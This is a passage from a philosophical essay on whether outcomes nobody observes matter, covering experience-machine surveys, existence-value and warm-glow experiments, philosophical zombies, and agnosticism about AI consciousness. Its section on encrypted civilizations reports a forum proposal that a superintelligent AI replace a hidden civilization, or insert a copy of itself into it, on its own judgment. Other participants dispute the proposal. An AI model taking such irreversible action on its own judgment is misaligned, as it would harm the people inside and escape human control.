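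In a 2018 study by Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven, 29 per cent of participants accepted a short version of Nozick's offer, but 53 per cent accepted a pill that produced similarly pleasant experiences. A pill is more familiar than a tank with electrodes, which may explain the difference. But the pill also leaves a person in contact with her real friends and surroundings, and changes only how she feels about them. The result therefore fits equally well with an objection to losing contact with reality and with a dislike of the tank. In the same study, 89 per cent accepted a pill that improves a person's abilities.

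Guido Löhr found in 2018 that philosophers answered different versions of the story only slightly more consistently than other people, although some philosophers had hoped that experts would do better. Among those who chose reality, 46 per cent of the philosophers and 39 per cent of the others had misread or embellished the story.

### The answers that did not count

Respondents to Boris's case have to say what is best *for him*, whereas the sender wants the colonists to live for the colonists' own sake. Researchers who study the machine usually exclude motives like the sender's, because they are testing a theory of well-being.

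Nozick told readers not to worry about others when deciding whether to plug in, but some of Weijers's students still refused because they had responsibilities to other people, and Löhr's philosophers gave answers such as "I cannot ignore my husband and son". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts these as possible failures to follow instructions, and they may well be useless as evidence about hedonism. But a man who refuses perfect happiness because his son would have to manage without him cares about something he would never experience. That is much closer to what the sender wants than any view about contact with reality.

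Weijers later looked at relationships directly. He asked 140 American adults online about a machine that would simulate improved versions of everyone they liked, and 42 per cent said they should accept it. He told another 101 people that their family and friends had all gone into machines of their own and could no longer be reached, and 68 per cent of them would accept. Weijers concludes in *There's No Place Like Home* (2019) that we care more about people than about reality.

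It is not clear whether he means the real people or the simulated ones. In the first version, a person who stays out of the machine keeps both her real family and the experience of having one. In the second, she loses both if she stays out, while the machine gives her back the experience. So the rise from 42 to 68 per cent could come from people who care about their actual relatives or from people who would settle for a good copy. To separate the two groups, a study would have to keep the relatives in reality and make their lives go well or badly depending on the choice, without the person in the machine ever finding out.

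### A coast that most people will never visit

Economists came to the same question through conservation. In "Conservation Reconsidered" (1967), John Krutilla noted that some people get satisfaction from knowing that part of the North American wilderness survives, even if they would be appalled to find themselves in it. A park's ticket sales don't measure its value to these people. Economists now use the term *existence value* for what people would pay for something to exist even though they will never see or use it.

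The existence of a wilderness has no market price, so researchers usually have to ask people what they would pay for it. The best-known survey followed the wreck of the tanker *Exxon Valdez*, which spilled about 11 million gallons of oil into Prince William Sound, Alaska, in March 1989. The state of Alaska hired Richard Carson, Robert Mitchell and several colleagues to estimate the loss to Americans who had no plans to visit the sound. In 1991 their interviewers spoke in person to 1,043 people from a random sample of households across the United States. They described a plan to escort tankers through the sound, which would prevent another such spill over the next ten years, and asked whether the respondent would vote for it if it meant a one-time tax increase of a certain amount for the household.

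About two thirds said yes at 10 dollars and about one third at 120. The median household would have paid about 31 dollars. With roughly 91 million households in the country, that comes to

31 × 91 million ≈ 2.8 billion dollars.

Exxon stood to lose a great deal of money if such figures were treated as reliable. The National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration, which had to write rules for assessing damage from oil spills, asked a panel led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow to examine the surveys. In 1993 the panel concluded that they can be reliable enough for a court to use as a starting point, but only under strict conditions. Interviewers should question a random sample, preferably in person. They should ask for a yes or no vote on a specific plan at a specific price, framed as what people would pay to prevent damage, not what they would accept to tolerate it. They should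 remind people that paying would leave them less money for other things and that other unspoiled places exist, allow them to decline to vote, and ask for their reasons. The panel also wanted the answers to depend on how much damage the plan would prevent.

An Exxon-funded study had already suggested that they might not. William Desvousges and his colleagues asked shoppers in Atlanta what they would pay to cover ponds of waste oil in which migrating birds were drowning, and varied the number of birds they told each shopper about.

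| Birds saved each year | Average payment | Payment per bird |
|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | $80 | 4 cents |
| 20,000 | $78 | 0.4 cents |
| 200,000 | $88 | 0.04 cents |

When the number of birds rose a hundredfold, from 2,000 to 200,000, the average amount people said they would pay rose by only 8 dollars, or 10 per cent. That is odd if they were paying for the birds. Daniel Kahneman and Jack Knetsch had argued in 1992 that people who answer such questions are buying "moral satisfaction", which would explain the small increase, because supporting a good cause feels much the same however many birds it saves.

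Defenders of the surveys replied that shoppers had also heard what share of all the birds was at risk. The share was under 1 per cent for the two smaller numbers and about 2 per cent for the largest, so a person who cared about the whole population had little reason to offer different amounts. Carson's 1997 review of other tests found that most did show people offering more money for larger benefits. A shopper may also care about birds without having a feel for the difference between 20,000 and 200,000. Weak sensitivity to numbers is good evidence that the amounts people offered are poor measurements, but only moderate evidence that nobody cared about the birds.

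The Alaska survey is limited in a different way as evidence about unobserved outcomes, because most of its respondents would hear about another spill on the news even though they would never visit Prince William Sound. Krutilla's wilderness lovers likewise get their satisfaction from *knowing* that the wilderness survives. Existence value as economists measure it could therefore be entirely a desire for good news, which a false report would satisfy just as well.

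### Gifts that change nothing

In 2008, Heidi Crumpler and Philip Grossman tested whether people would give real money to a charity when their gift didn't change how much it received. Each participant received 10 dollars and chose a charity, which would get exactly 10 dollars whatever she gave. If she gave 3 dollars, the experimenters would add 7, and if she gave nothing, they would add 10. The instructions made clear that her gift would only save the experimenters money.

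About 57 per cent of the participants gave anyway, and the average gift was a fifth of the 10 dollars. Crumpler and Grossman took this as a measure of *warm glow*, a name the economist James Andreoni had popularized for the good feeling that comes from the act of giving. Andreoni describes a giver's preferences with a function

U(x, G, g),

where x is the money she keeps, G is the total the charity receives and g is her own gift. A person who cares only about the result has no use for g except as a way to increase G. In this experiment G was always 10, so she should have given nothing.

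The main alternative to the view that the sender cares about the colonists is that she pays for warm glow, the good feeling people get from giving. This predicts the same purchase, because she gets the feeling when she pays for the valve, whether it later holds or fails. Warm glow also explains why people offer about the same amount however many birds would be saved, and it doesn't require her to care about anything beyond her own experience.

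But Mirco Tonin and Michael Vlassopoulos found in 2014 that people gave about as much when the money openly went to the experimenter as they did in Crumpler and Grossman's arrangement. Some of the original participants may therefore have given to be polite to the experimenters, or to avoid looking greedy, without feeling any glow about the charity. Even if they all felt it, the experiment shows only that warm glow exists, not that it accounts for all giving.

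A 2017 experiment by Mark Ottoni-Wilhelm, Lise Vesterlund and Huan Xie gives a better idea of how much people give because they care about their own gift. Participants could buy books for a child whose home had burned down. Apart from a fixed sum from a foundation, nobody else would supply books. In one round the participant had $46 and the foundation gave $4. In another she had $40 and the foundation gave $10. The total was $50 both times, so a participant who cared only about how much she and the child ended up with would give exactly $6 less when the foundation gave $10. One who cared only about her own gift would give just a little less, because she was slightly poorer.

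When the foundation gave 6 dollars more, people cut their own gifts by about 97 per cent of that amount on average. When the foundation was already giving much more and went from 28 to 34 dollars, they cut their gifts by about 82 per cent of the increase. The experimenters concluded that concern for the child explained most of the giving and that warm glow played a small part. The participants did not know the children and would not see them open the books.

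Other results suggest that some people care more about not knowingly treating a stranger badly than about how well the stranger does. Jason Dana, Roberto Weber and Jason Kuang (2007) let people choose either 6 dollars for themselves and 1 dollar for a stranger, or 5 dollars each. Fourteen out of 19 chose the equal split. In a second version, participants could see their own payments but not the stranger's. The option that paid them more might pay the stranger either more or less. They could click a button to find out for free, but 14 out of 32 didn't.

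### An experiment that would separate belief from outcome

Even the study with the books does not separate two possible motives. A participant who gave less when the foundation paid more was responding to how many books she believed the child would get. She might have wanted the child to have the books, or to go home believing that the child had them. Economists rarely need to distinguish these motives, because the participants' beliefs were true.

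The pill offered to the sender would separate them, and an experimenter could set up a similar choice. Suppose the sender can either send the child $30 worth of books and be left convinced that nothing was sent, or send nothing and be left convinced that the books arrived. The sender keeps the same amount of money either way, and afterwards forgets having chosen.

| What she cares about | Crumpler and Grossman's design | The two rounds with books | The choice she will forget |
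|---|---|---|---|
| The child or charity doing well | Gives nothing | Gives $6 less | Sends the books |
| Believing that they are doing well | Gives nothing | Gives $6 less | Takes the comforting belief |
| The feeling of having given | Gives something | Gives slightly less | Takes the comforting belief |

Only the last design separates the first row from the second. She could still enjoy feeling noble for the few seconds before she forgets, so the design doesn't quite eliminate the glow. But an experimenter could make the false belief last for weeks, and then a person who wanted only good feelings would do much better not to send the books.

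The difficult part of the experiment is making participants forget. The sedative midazolam stops patients from forming new memories while it acts, so a version of the experiment might be possible, though an ethics committee would probably object. A survey could present the same choice as a story, as the machine studies do, but it would have the same problem with people who don't accept the story.

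### From what people want to what they should want

None of these results could show that the sender's preference is legitimate. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses money as an example. Most people value wealth, but someone who doesn't isn't necessarily making a mistake. The encyclopedia presents a more careful argument as stronger, namely that the best explanation of why so many people care about reality is that reality is valuable. Every other explanation that fits the data weakens that argument, and the machine studies have produced several.

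People's opinions about principles are also unstable. Weijers reports that people answer confidently when he asks whether an event they never experience in any way can make their lives better or worse, but often contradict themselves when he then asks about being insulted behind their backs. The result of an opinion survey would therefore depend on which question it asked.

The data bear more directly on the claim that nobody really has such preferences, and that people who say they care about the unseen are always after some experience of their own. Because this claim is about everybody, even a modest number of people who knowingly give up better experiences for something they will not experience would count against it. The man who would not leave his son and the respondents who sent Boris back to a duller life at least say they would do so.

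Matthew Silverstein argues that pleasure shapes all our desires, so even the desire to stay out of the machine comes from a pursuit of pleasure that we may not notice. He may be right about where the desire came from. But a woman may have learned to care about other people because their smiles once pleased her, and still want the colonists to live even though she will never see them smile. If Silverstein means instead that she is pursuing pleasure now without noticing it, he has to say what choice would count against his view. The choice she will forget is a good candidate. Until someone finds a way to offer it, the experiments make it likely, but not certain, that some people want what the sender wants.

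## Differences that nobody anywhere could detect

The colonists can detect whether they are alive, even though the sender cannot. Philosophers have also described several pairs of worlds that seem to differ in ways nobody anywhere could detect. For each pair, we can ask whether the worlds really differ and, if so, whether it matters which one exists.

### A beautiful world and a heap of filth

In *The Methods of Ethics* (1874), Henry Sidgwick found that nothing people call good, other than qualities of human beings, seemed good apart from all consciousness. He thought nobody would consider it rational to produce beauty in nature "apart from any possible contemplation of it by human beings". He thought beauty could still be objective, because people who call it objective mean that one standard of beauty is valid for all minds, not that beauty exists apart from every mind. He also allowed that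 an artist may devote himself to beautiful things without thinking about who will look at them. But he believed that anyone who saw the alternatives clearly would agree that such things are worth pursuing only if they contribute to happiness or to the excellence of human life.

Moore quoted this passage in *Hedonism*, a chapter of *Principia Ethica* (1903), and replied that he, for one, did consider it rational. He asked his readers to imagine a world with the finest mountains, rivers, sunsets and stars, all in perfect proportion, and another that is "simply one heap of filth". No human being could ever live in or see either world. Moore still thought it better that the beautiful one exist, and that we would have a duty to produce it if we could do nothing better. He admitted that we will almost certainly never face this choice. But Sidgwick had excluded every good beyond human existence,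 so a single imaginable exception was enough to refute him.

Moore ruled out only human visitors. If we also rule out animals, aliens and gods, the two worlds become observationally identical, but only trivially, because neither contains any observations. They still differ, since one has rivers where the other has filth. We can say what a visitor would see in each, which is all that Schlick and Carnap required for a claim to have content.

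Showing that the difference matters is harder. To compare the worlds, a reader has to picture them, and picturing a heap of filth is unpleasant in itself. Moore also filled the ugly world with whatever most disgusts us. Human disgust probably evolved to keep people away from rot and disease, so it may be a poor guide to a world where nobody can fall ill. Moore could answer that we also rely on imagination when we think about the colonists. But the colonists have their own view of how their lives are going, which could confirm or correct ours, and Moore's worlds contain nobody with such a view.

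Choosing the beautiful world also requires no sacrifice, so, as in Rowland's version of Boris, anybody with the slightest doubt about Sidgwick's principle should choose it. A better test would be whether it is worth giving somebody a headache to replace the filth with mountains. Moore might have said no. Later in *Principia Ethica* he conceded that beauty nobody is aware of has negligible value compared with the enjoyment of beauty. In *Ethics* (1912) he went further, suggesting that nothing is good in itself unless it contains both some feeling and some other form of consciousness. On that view the beautiful world contains nothing good in itself, and Moore's position is close to Sidgwick's.

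### A colony of zombies

If only consciousness gives a world value, a more troubling pair of worlds would differ in consciousness alone. The philosophical zombies in Chalmers's *Zombies and the Explanatory Gap* (2018) match conscious people atom for atom. Suppose the colonists are zombies who eat breakfast, quarrel and write in the log that they are happy, but feel nothing. The sender would surely think her hopes had failed, though no instrument could detect what was wrong.

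David Chalmers argued in *The Conscious Mind* (1996) that a whole world of zombies is possible.

1. We can conceive, without contradiction, of a world physically identical to ours in which nobody is conscious.
2. If a world remains conceivable after ideal reflection, it is possible.
3. If a zombie world is possible, the physical facts alone do not settle who is conscious.
4. So consciousness is something over and above the physical facts.

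*P-Zombies Would Report Qualia*, a blog post about the dispute, supports the first step with the example of a superintelligent being that knows the position of every particle in some region of the universe. Chalmers thinks somebody would still have to tell it that the people there have experiences. It could work out from the water molecules, without being told, that the region contains rivers.

Chalmers does not think there are any zombies among us. He thinks that laws connect brain states with experiences in our world, but that these laws could have been different. Other philosophers deny that we can really conceive of zombies. According to *Zapping the Zombies*, Ludwig Wittgenstein, Gilbert Ryle and Daniel Dennett all gave arguments that imply this, but many people think those arguments give too much weight to behaviour and too little to what happens inside the organism.

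### Yudkowsky's case against zombies

Yudkowsky uses the ship to defend belief in things that nobody at home can check, but he rejects zombies. In *Zombies! Zombies?* he suggests that they seem easy to imagine because we think of consciousness as a listener who hears our thoughts but doesn't produce them. When you open the refrigerator and find no orange juice, your brain forms the words "Darn, I'm out of orange juice". In this picture, a zombie's brain forms the same words, but no listener hears them.

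But people also talk about the listener. When you say aloud that you are aware of your thoughts, your awareness seems to help move your lips. In the zombie world, lips make the same movements for purely physical reasons, and those reasons must also be present in our world, because the atoms are the same. Chalmers accepts that his zombie twin writes the same books about consciousness as he does.

Yudkowsky's main target is *epiphenomenalism*, the view that consciousness exists but has no effect on the physical world. If it is true, the physical process that typed Chalmers's books would have typed them whether or not anybody was conscious, so that process isn't a reliable way to find out about consciousness. The books would be correct in our world only by what Yudkowsky calls a miracle. An epiphenomenalist therefore has to believe in a special property, a separate physical reason why people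 talk about it, and a lucky match between the two. Descartes, who believed in a soul that moves the body, needed fewer assumptions, and so do reductionists, who think consciousness is a physical process we don't yet understand. Yudkowsky concludes that epiphenomenalism is less probable than either view.

He also argues that something can be conceivable without being possible. Someone looking at 3, 5 and 7 may see no contradiction in the claim that all odd numbers are prime, but 9 is a counterexample. Even for some very simple kinds of logical formula, nobody knows a fast general method for checking whether a set of statements is consistent. Our failure so far to find a contradiction in the zombie world is therefore weak evidence that it has none.

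Chalmers has answered that most of this counts against epiphenomenalism, not against the possibility of zombies, and that he accepts that possibility without being committed to epiphenomenalism. For instance, physics describes how particles affect one another but may leave out what they are in themselves. If consciousness is part of that hidden nature, it has effects in our world, and something else has the same effects in the zombie world. This reply seems correct, but it doesn't address Yudkowsky's doubt about whether zombies are conceivable. That doubt is a reason to suspend judgment about zombies, not a proof that they are impossible.

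Yudkowsky, the best-known defender of the spaceship case, does not accept every undetectable difference. Tested laws imply that the ship still exists, but in his view they don't imply a kind of consciousness that has no physical effects, which would be an additional invisible entity. He opens *Belief in the Implied Invisible* by warning readers not to conclude from his argument against zombies that anything they can't see doesn't exist.

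Even someone who sides with Chalmers has good reason to think that the colonists are conscious. The sender knows that her own brain produces experiences. A law that makes all brains like hers conscious is simpler than one that singles out her brain or stops working at her horizon. Her evidence for this law is weaker than her evidence for the laws of motion, because she is generalizing from one brain. But to suppose that the colonists turned into zombies on the way, she would have to add an exception to a simpler law, just as she would to suppose that the ship vanished.

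### Detecting one's own consciousness

A person with a toothache seems to know that she does not live in the zombie world. So the two worlds may not be identical to every observer, depending on what we mean by an observer.

If an observer is anything that records signals, as in Malament's definitions, our world and the zombie world are observationally identical, because every diary, photograph and brain scan in ours has an exact copy in the other. If observing requires experience, the zombie world has no observers, and every toothache in our world is an observation with no counterpart there. In that case, as with the two ship worlds, the people whose lives are at stake can tell the difference, so the worlds fall short of the third grade.

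Chalmers relies on the second meaning when he explains how he knows that he is conscious. He holds that having a red experience justifies his belief that he is having one. His zombie twin makes the same claim but has no such experience, so it lacks the justification. Yudkowsky objects that Chalmers wrote this defence in a physical book, and that the twin wrote it too.

They may both be partly right, because "detect" can mean either responding to something or feeling it. A smoke alarm that rang whether or not there was smoke would not be detecting smoke. If consciousness has no physical effects, a person who says "I am in pain" is like that alarm, because she would have said it even without the pain. But the pain hurts whether or not anyone reports it correctly, and for ethics the hurting matters more than the report. A mute patient who can't form any judgment about her toothache still has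 a reason to want it gone.

More precisely, our world and the zombie world are identical to every *outside* observer and in every physical record. Each colonist has her own experiences directly, so the sender's hope that the colonists are conscious concerns something that is not hidden from everybody. Moore's two worlds belong to the third grade without this qualification, and the importance of the difference between them is also the easiest to doubt.

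### Whom to save from the trolley

In *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers uses a runaway trolley to ask whether zombies matter morally. One conscious human is tied to one track and five zombies to the other, and you must choose which track the trolley takes. Many people would save the human, and Chalmers is fairly confident that they are right. He is even more confident when there is only one zombie.

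He then replaces the human with a chicken and the five zombies with a whole planet of them. People disagree about this version, and his own intuitions are unclear, but in practice he would kill the chicken. One reason is uncertainty about ethics. If there is one chance in a thousand that a zombie matters as much as a conscious chicken, then 1,000 zombies have the same expected moral value as one chicken, and a planet of eight billion has the same as eight million chickens. The other is that zombies may have intelligence, rationality and goals, which may be worth something without consciousness. Some environmentalists believe that a forest matters for its own sake, even though it feels nothing. If it does, a zombie presumably does too.

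If the zombies were exact physical duplicates of people, nobody could knowingly face this choice, because no examination would show which track held the zombies. But Chalmers also allows a looser definition, on which a zombie only has to behave or function like a person. Such a being might have silicon chips instead of neurons, so we could tell it apart from a person, though we might still not know whether it was conscious.

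It is hard to explain why consciousness should make so much moral difference. Hedonists have a simple explanation, since zombies feel neither pleasure nor pain. A zombie colony therefore counts the same as an empty planet in the utilitarian sum. But this explanation also denies moral status to what Chalmers calls philosophical Vulcans, an extreme version of the unemotional aliens in *Star Trek*. They consciously think and perceive, but never feel pleasure or pain. Chalmers thinks it would be monstrous to kill a Vulcan to save an hour's drive.

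A hedonist could call this a stray intuition, so Chalmers adds an argument about people whose feelings are very faint. If they matter as much as anybody else, it would be strange if the tiny step from faint feelings to none made an enormous moral difference. If they matter much less, then people with a narrow emotional range matter less than people with a wide one, which he finds obviously false.

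Vulcans can still want things, such as to advance science. But on a common account of desire, to want something is to be disposed to pursue it, and zombies have those dispositions too, so desire wouldn't explain why Vulcans matter and zombies don't. Smithies, in *Affective Consciousness and Moral Status*, concludes that any explanation of why zombies lack moral status would also exclude Vulcans, and he is willing to exclude them. Chalmers replies that things can be meaningful, and so valuable, only *to* a conscious being. On this view, friendship and success have value for a Vulcan beyond the value of her experiences, but they would have none if she were not conscious.

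Chalmers calls this explanation speculative, and it comes close to restating the intuition it is meant to explain. He is also open to zombies having some moral status. Whether Chalmers or Smithies is right, the sender loses what she hoped for if the colonists are zombies. The two would disagree about whether she loses it if the colonists are Vulcans.

### If there is nothing for zombies to lack

*Illusionists*, such as Dennett and Keith Frankish, deny that the zombie colony differs from the ordinary one. They hold that *phenomenal consciousness*, the private feel that experiences seem to have, is an illusion. On their view, the brain represents its own states as having mysterious inner qualities, but nothing has those qualities. A zombie would be under the same illusion for the same reasons.

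Illusionists still think torture is harmful. They can say that having a burned hand is bad for someone because she struggles to get away, can't think about anything else and begs for it to stop. Chalmers's five zombies would beg in the same way, so an illusionist should save them over the one human, if everything else is equal. The usual objection to illusionism is that seeming to be in agony is already agony. Illusionists answer that "seeming" here means only that the brain forms a certain representation, which many people find hard to believe about their own pain.

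François Kammerer draws a more limited conclusion in "Ethics Without Sentience" (2022), arguing that if materialism is true, phenomenal consciousness is probably not especially important for ethics, even if it exists. His argument is roughly that, for a materialist, a conscious state differs from similar unconscious states only in some detail of how the brain works, and it would be surprising if that detail separated what matters a great deal from what hardly matters. We may think it does because introspection makes consciousness seem like more than a brain process, but materialists believe this appearance is misleading.

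Kammerer's argument gives a materialist a reason to look for another basis for moral status, perhaps what a creature wants. But a person in agony doesn't need a theory of consciousness to judge that her agony is bad, and learning that materialism is true would not make her feel any better. Kammerer has to explain why rejecting the theory should also discredit her judgment.

### Minds under a lost key

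Encryption is another way to hide a mind. *Homomorphic encryption* lets a computer work on data without decrypting them. Someone encrypts two numbers with a public key, the computer combines the encrypted numbers, and a secret key decrypts the result to give their sum or product. Programs can be broken down into additions and multiplications, so a computer could in principle run a whole simulated civilization while its memory looked like noise to anyone who inspected it. If the secret key were then destroyed, nobody outside could find out whether the inhabitants were happy or suffering. The case assumes that a simulated person can be conscious, which many philosophers dispute.

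The inhabitants of these worlds would know how their own lives were going, so the worlds are not identical to every observer. In this respect the encrypted computer is like the sealed torture box. Its contents are also less well hidden than the colony. In ordinary public-key schemes, the public key and the scrambled data together allow only one correct decoding, so there is a fact about what happens inside. Discovering it is logically possible, because somebody with unlimited computing power could decode the data. The obstacle is the amount of work. A common standard of security requires the best known attack to take about 2¹²⁸ steps, which at a trillion steps a second is about 10¹⁹ years, roughly a billion times the age of the universe.

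Participants in one online forum discussion asked what a superintelligent AI should do if it found a planet-sized computer running such a civilization. One favored replacing the civilization, because the hidden lives might be horrible and the same hardware could support many more happy people if it weren't wasting computing power on encryption.

He also argued that a hidden civilization is probably a bad one. Suppose that civilizations range evenly from −100, the most horrible, to 100, the best, and that outsiders judge each closed box by the average of all the boxes still closed. At first the average is 0, so every civilization above 0 gains by publishing a proof of what goes on inside. The boxes that stay closed then average −50, which gives those above −50 a reason to publish, and so on until only the worst remain hidden.

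The person who posed the problem replied that killing people is bad, and cared more about existing people than about happier ones who could replace them. They also identified two weak assumptions in the argument about hiding: that civilizations share roughly the same values, and that what happens to a civilization reflects what most of its inhabitants want. People living under a tyrant, for example, may not have chosen to stay hidden. The argument also requires that the inhabitants knew, while they still had the key, that somebody would come looking.

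Another participant thought that the civilization had probably encrypted itself for protection and that outsiders should leave it alone. The person who posed the problem generally favoured letting civilizations run their own affairs, but would intervene in cases of extreme suffering. Any such threshold is difficult to apply to a box that nobody can read.

Another proposal avoids choosing blindly. Whoever runs the computation may also be able to encrypt new data into it, so the AI could insert a copy of itself to look for atrocities and stop any it found. The AI outside would never learn what its copy had done. Like the sender in the spaceship thought experiment, it would have to decide whether to trust the copy before sending it in. One reader doubted that anybody could write a copy in the right format for a world whose instruction manual was lost.

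The participants didn't agree on whether to preserve the civilization, but they argued on the assumption that its inhabitants matter. One of them said that making experiences unrecognizable from outside can't make them any less physical. This seems right if there were experiences before the encryption. A view on which the inhabitants stop mattering when the key is lost has the same odd result as the contact view, since nothing inside the computer changes at that moment.

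### Tests for consciousness in AI systems

Existing AI systems raise a problem similar to the one zombies raise, though they are not zombies in the strict sense because they are not physical duplicates of anything we know to be conscious. Someone can know everything about an AI system's hardware and behaviour and still not know whether it has experiences. Philosophers and scientists have disagreed about whether any test could settle this.

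McClelland (2024), in *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness*, holds that any answer to whether machines are conscious should rest on solid scientific evidence, and that nobody has enough of it. Some philosophers think consciousness depends on biology and others think it depends on functional organization, but in his view both groups overestimate what the evidence shows. Our evidence about consciousness comes from humans and other animals, and he thinks we hit an "epistemic wall" when we try to extend it to machines.

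Someone can be agnostic because there is no test *yet* or because no test is *possible*. McClelland calls these soft and hard agnosticism and calls his own position "hard-ish", since he sees no way to get a valid test in the foreseeable future but doesn't claim that there could never be one. *AI and Consciousness* (2026) also endorses agnosticism, and advises against basing any decision on the hope of an answer soon. Babic and Wilson (2026), in *The Problem of Other AI Minds*, are provisionally pessimistic. They review the main ways philosophers justify the belief that other people have minds, and argue that even if these work for humans and some animals, they are unlikely to work for AI systems. *Consciousness, AI, and the Limits of Scientific Explanation* (2026) takes the hard position that science can never settle the matter, because its methods are unsuited to first-person questions.

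The closest thing to a reply is an argument by the philosopher Taylor, which appears in *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026). Taylor argues that the differences between humans and AI programs don't show that the programs lack consciousness, just as the great differences between humans and octopuses don't show that octopuses lack it. This is a good answer to somebody who is sure that machines can't be conscious, but McClelland can accept it because he says only that we don't know. Octopuses also have neurons and a shared evolutionary history with us, so the evidence from humans extends to them more easily than to AI programs.

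According to Sorbonne Université's *Two replies to Dawkins on AI consciousness*, the biologist Richard Dawkins spent three days talking to Anthropic's Claude in 2026 and told it that it was conscious even if it didn't know it was. He argued that if a machine passes a sufficiently rich interrogation, we have less reason to deny that it is conscious. But in *Zombies! Zombies?*, Yudkowsky had already imagined an unconscious AI that learned to talk about consciousness by studying a thousand people's attempts to discuss it. He called the result a recorded imitation of somebody else talking. Unlike that AI's words, a zombie's words arise inside it for the same physical reasons as ours. His argument against zombies therefore does not imply that every machine that talks about its inner life has one, and a language model's fluency is weaker evidence of consciousness than the same words from a person.

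*A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that a theory of consciousness must be falsifiable and non-trivial, and that no such theory could count a basic language model as conscious. Even if that is correct, the conclusion that such models are not conscious also requires the true theory of consciousness to be testable. A realist about the spaceship has reason to question that assumption, because it rules out a fact on the grounds that nobody could check it.

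The kind of agnosticism also affects what people should do. If there is no test yet, they can sometimes postpone decisions and fund research. If no test is possible, waiting achieves nothing, and they have to weigh two possible mistakes, as the sender weighs the chance that a valve will fail. They may harm conscious machines by treating them as tools. Or they may care for something that McClelland, in a summary from the University of Cambridge, compares to a toaster, while they harm conscious beings on an enormous scale. The sender's position is easier in one respect, because engineers can test other valves to estimate how often valves like hers fail. Nobody has a collection of machines already known to be conscious or unconscious from which to make a similar estimate.
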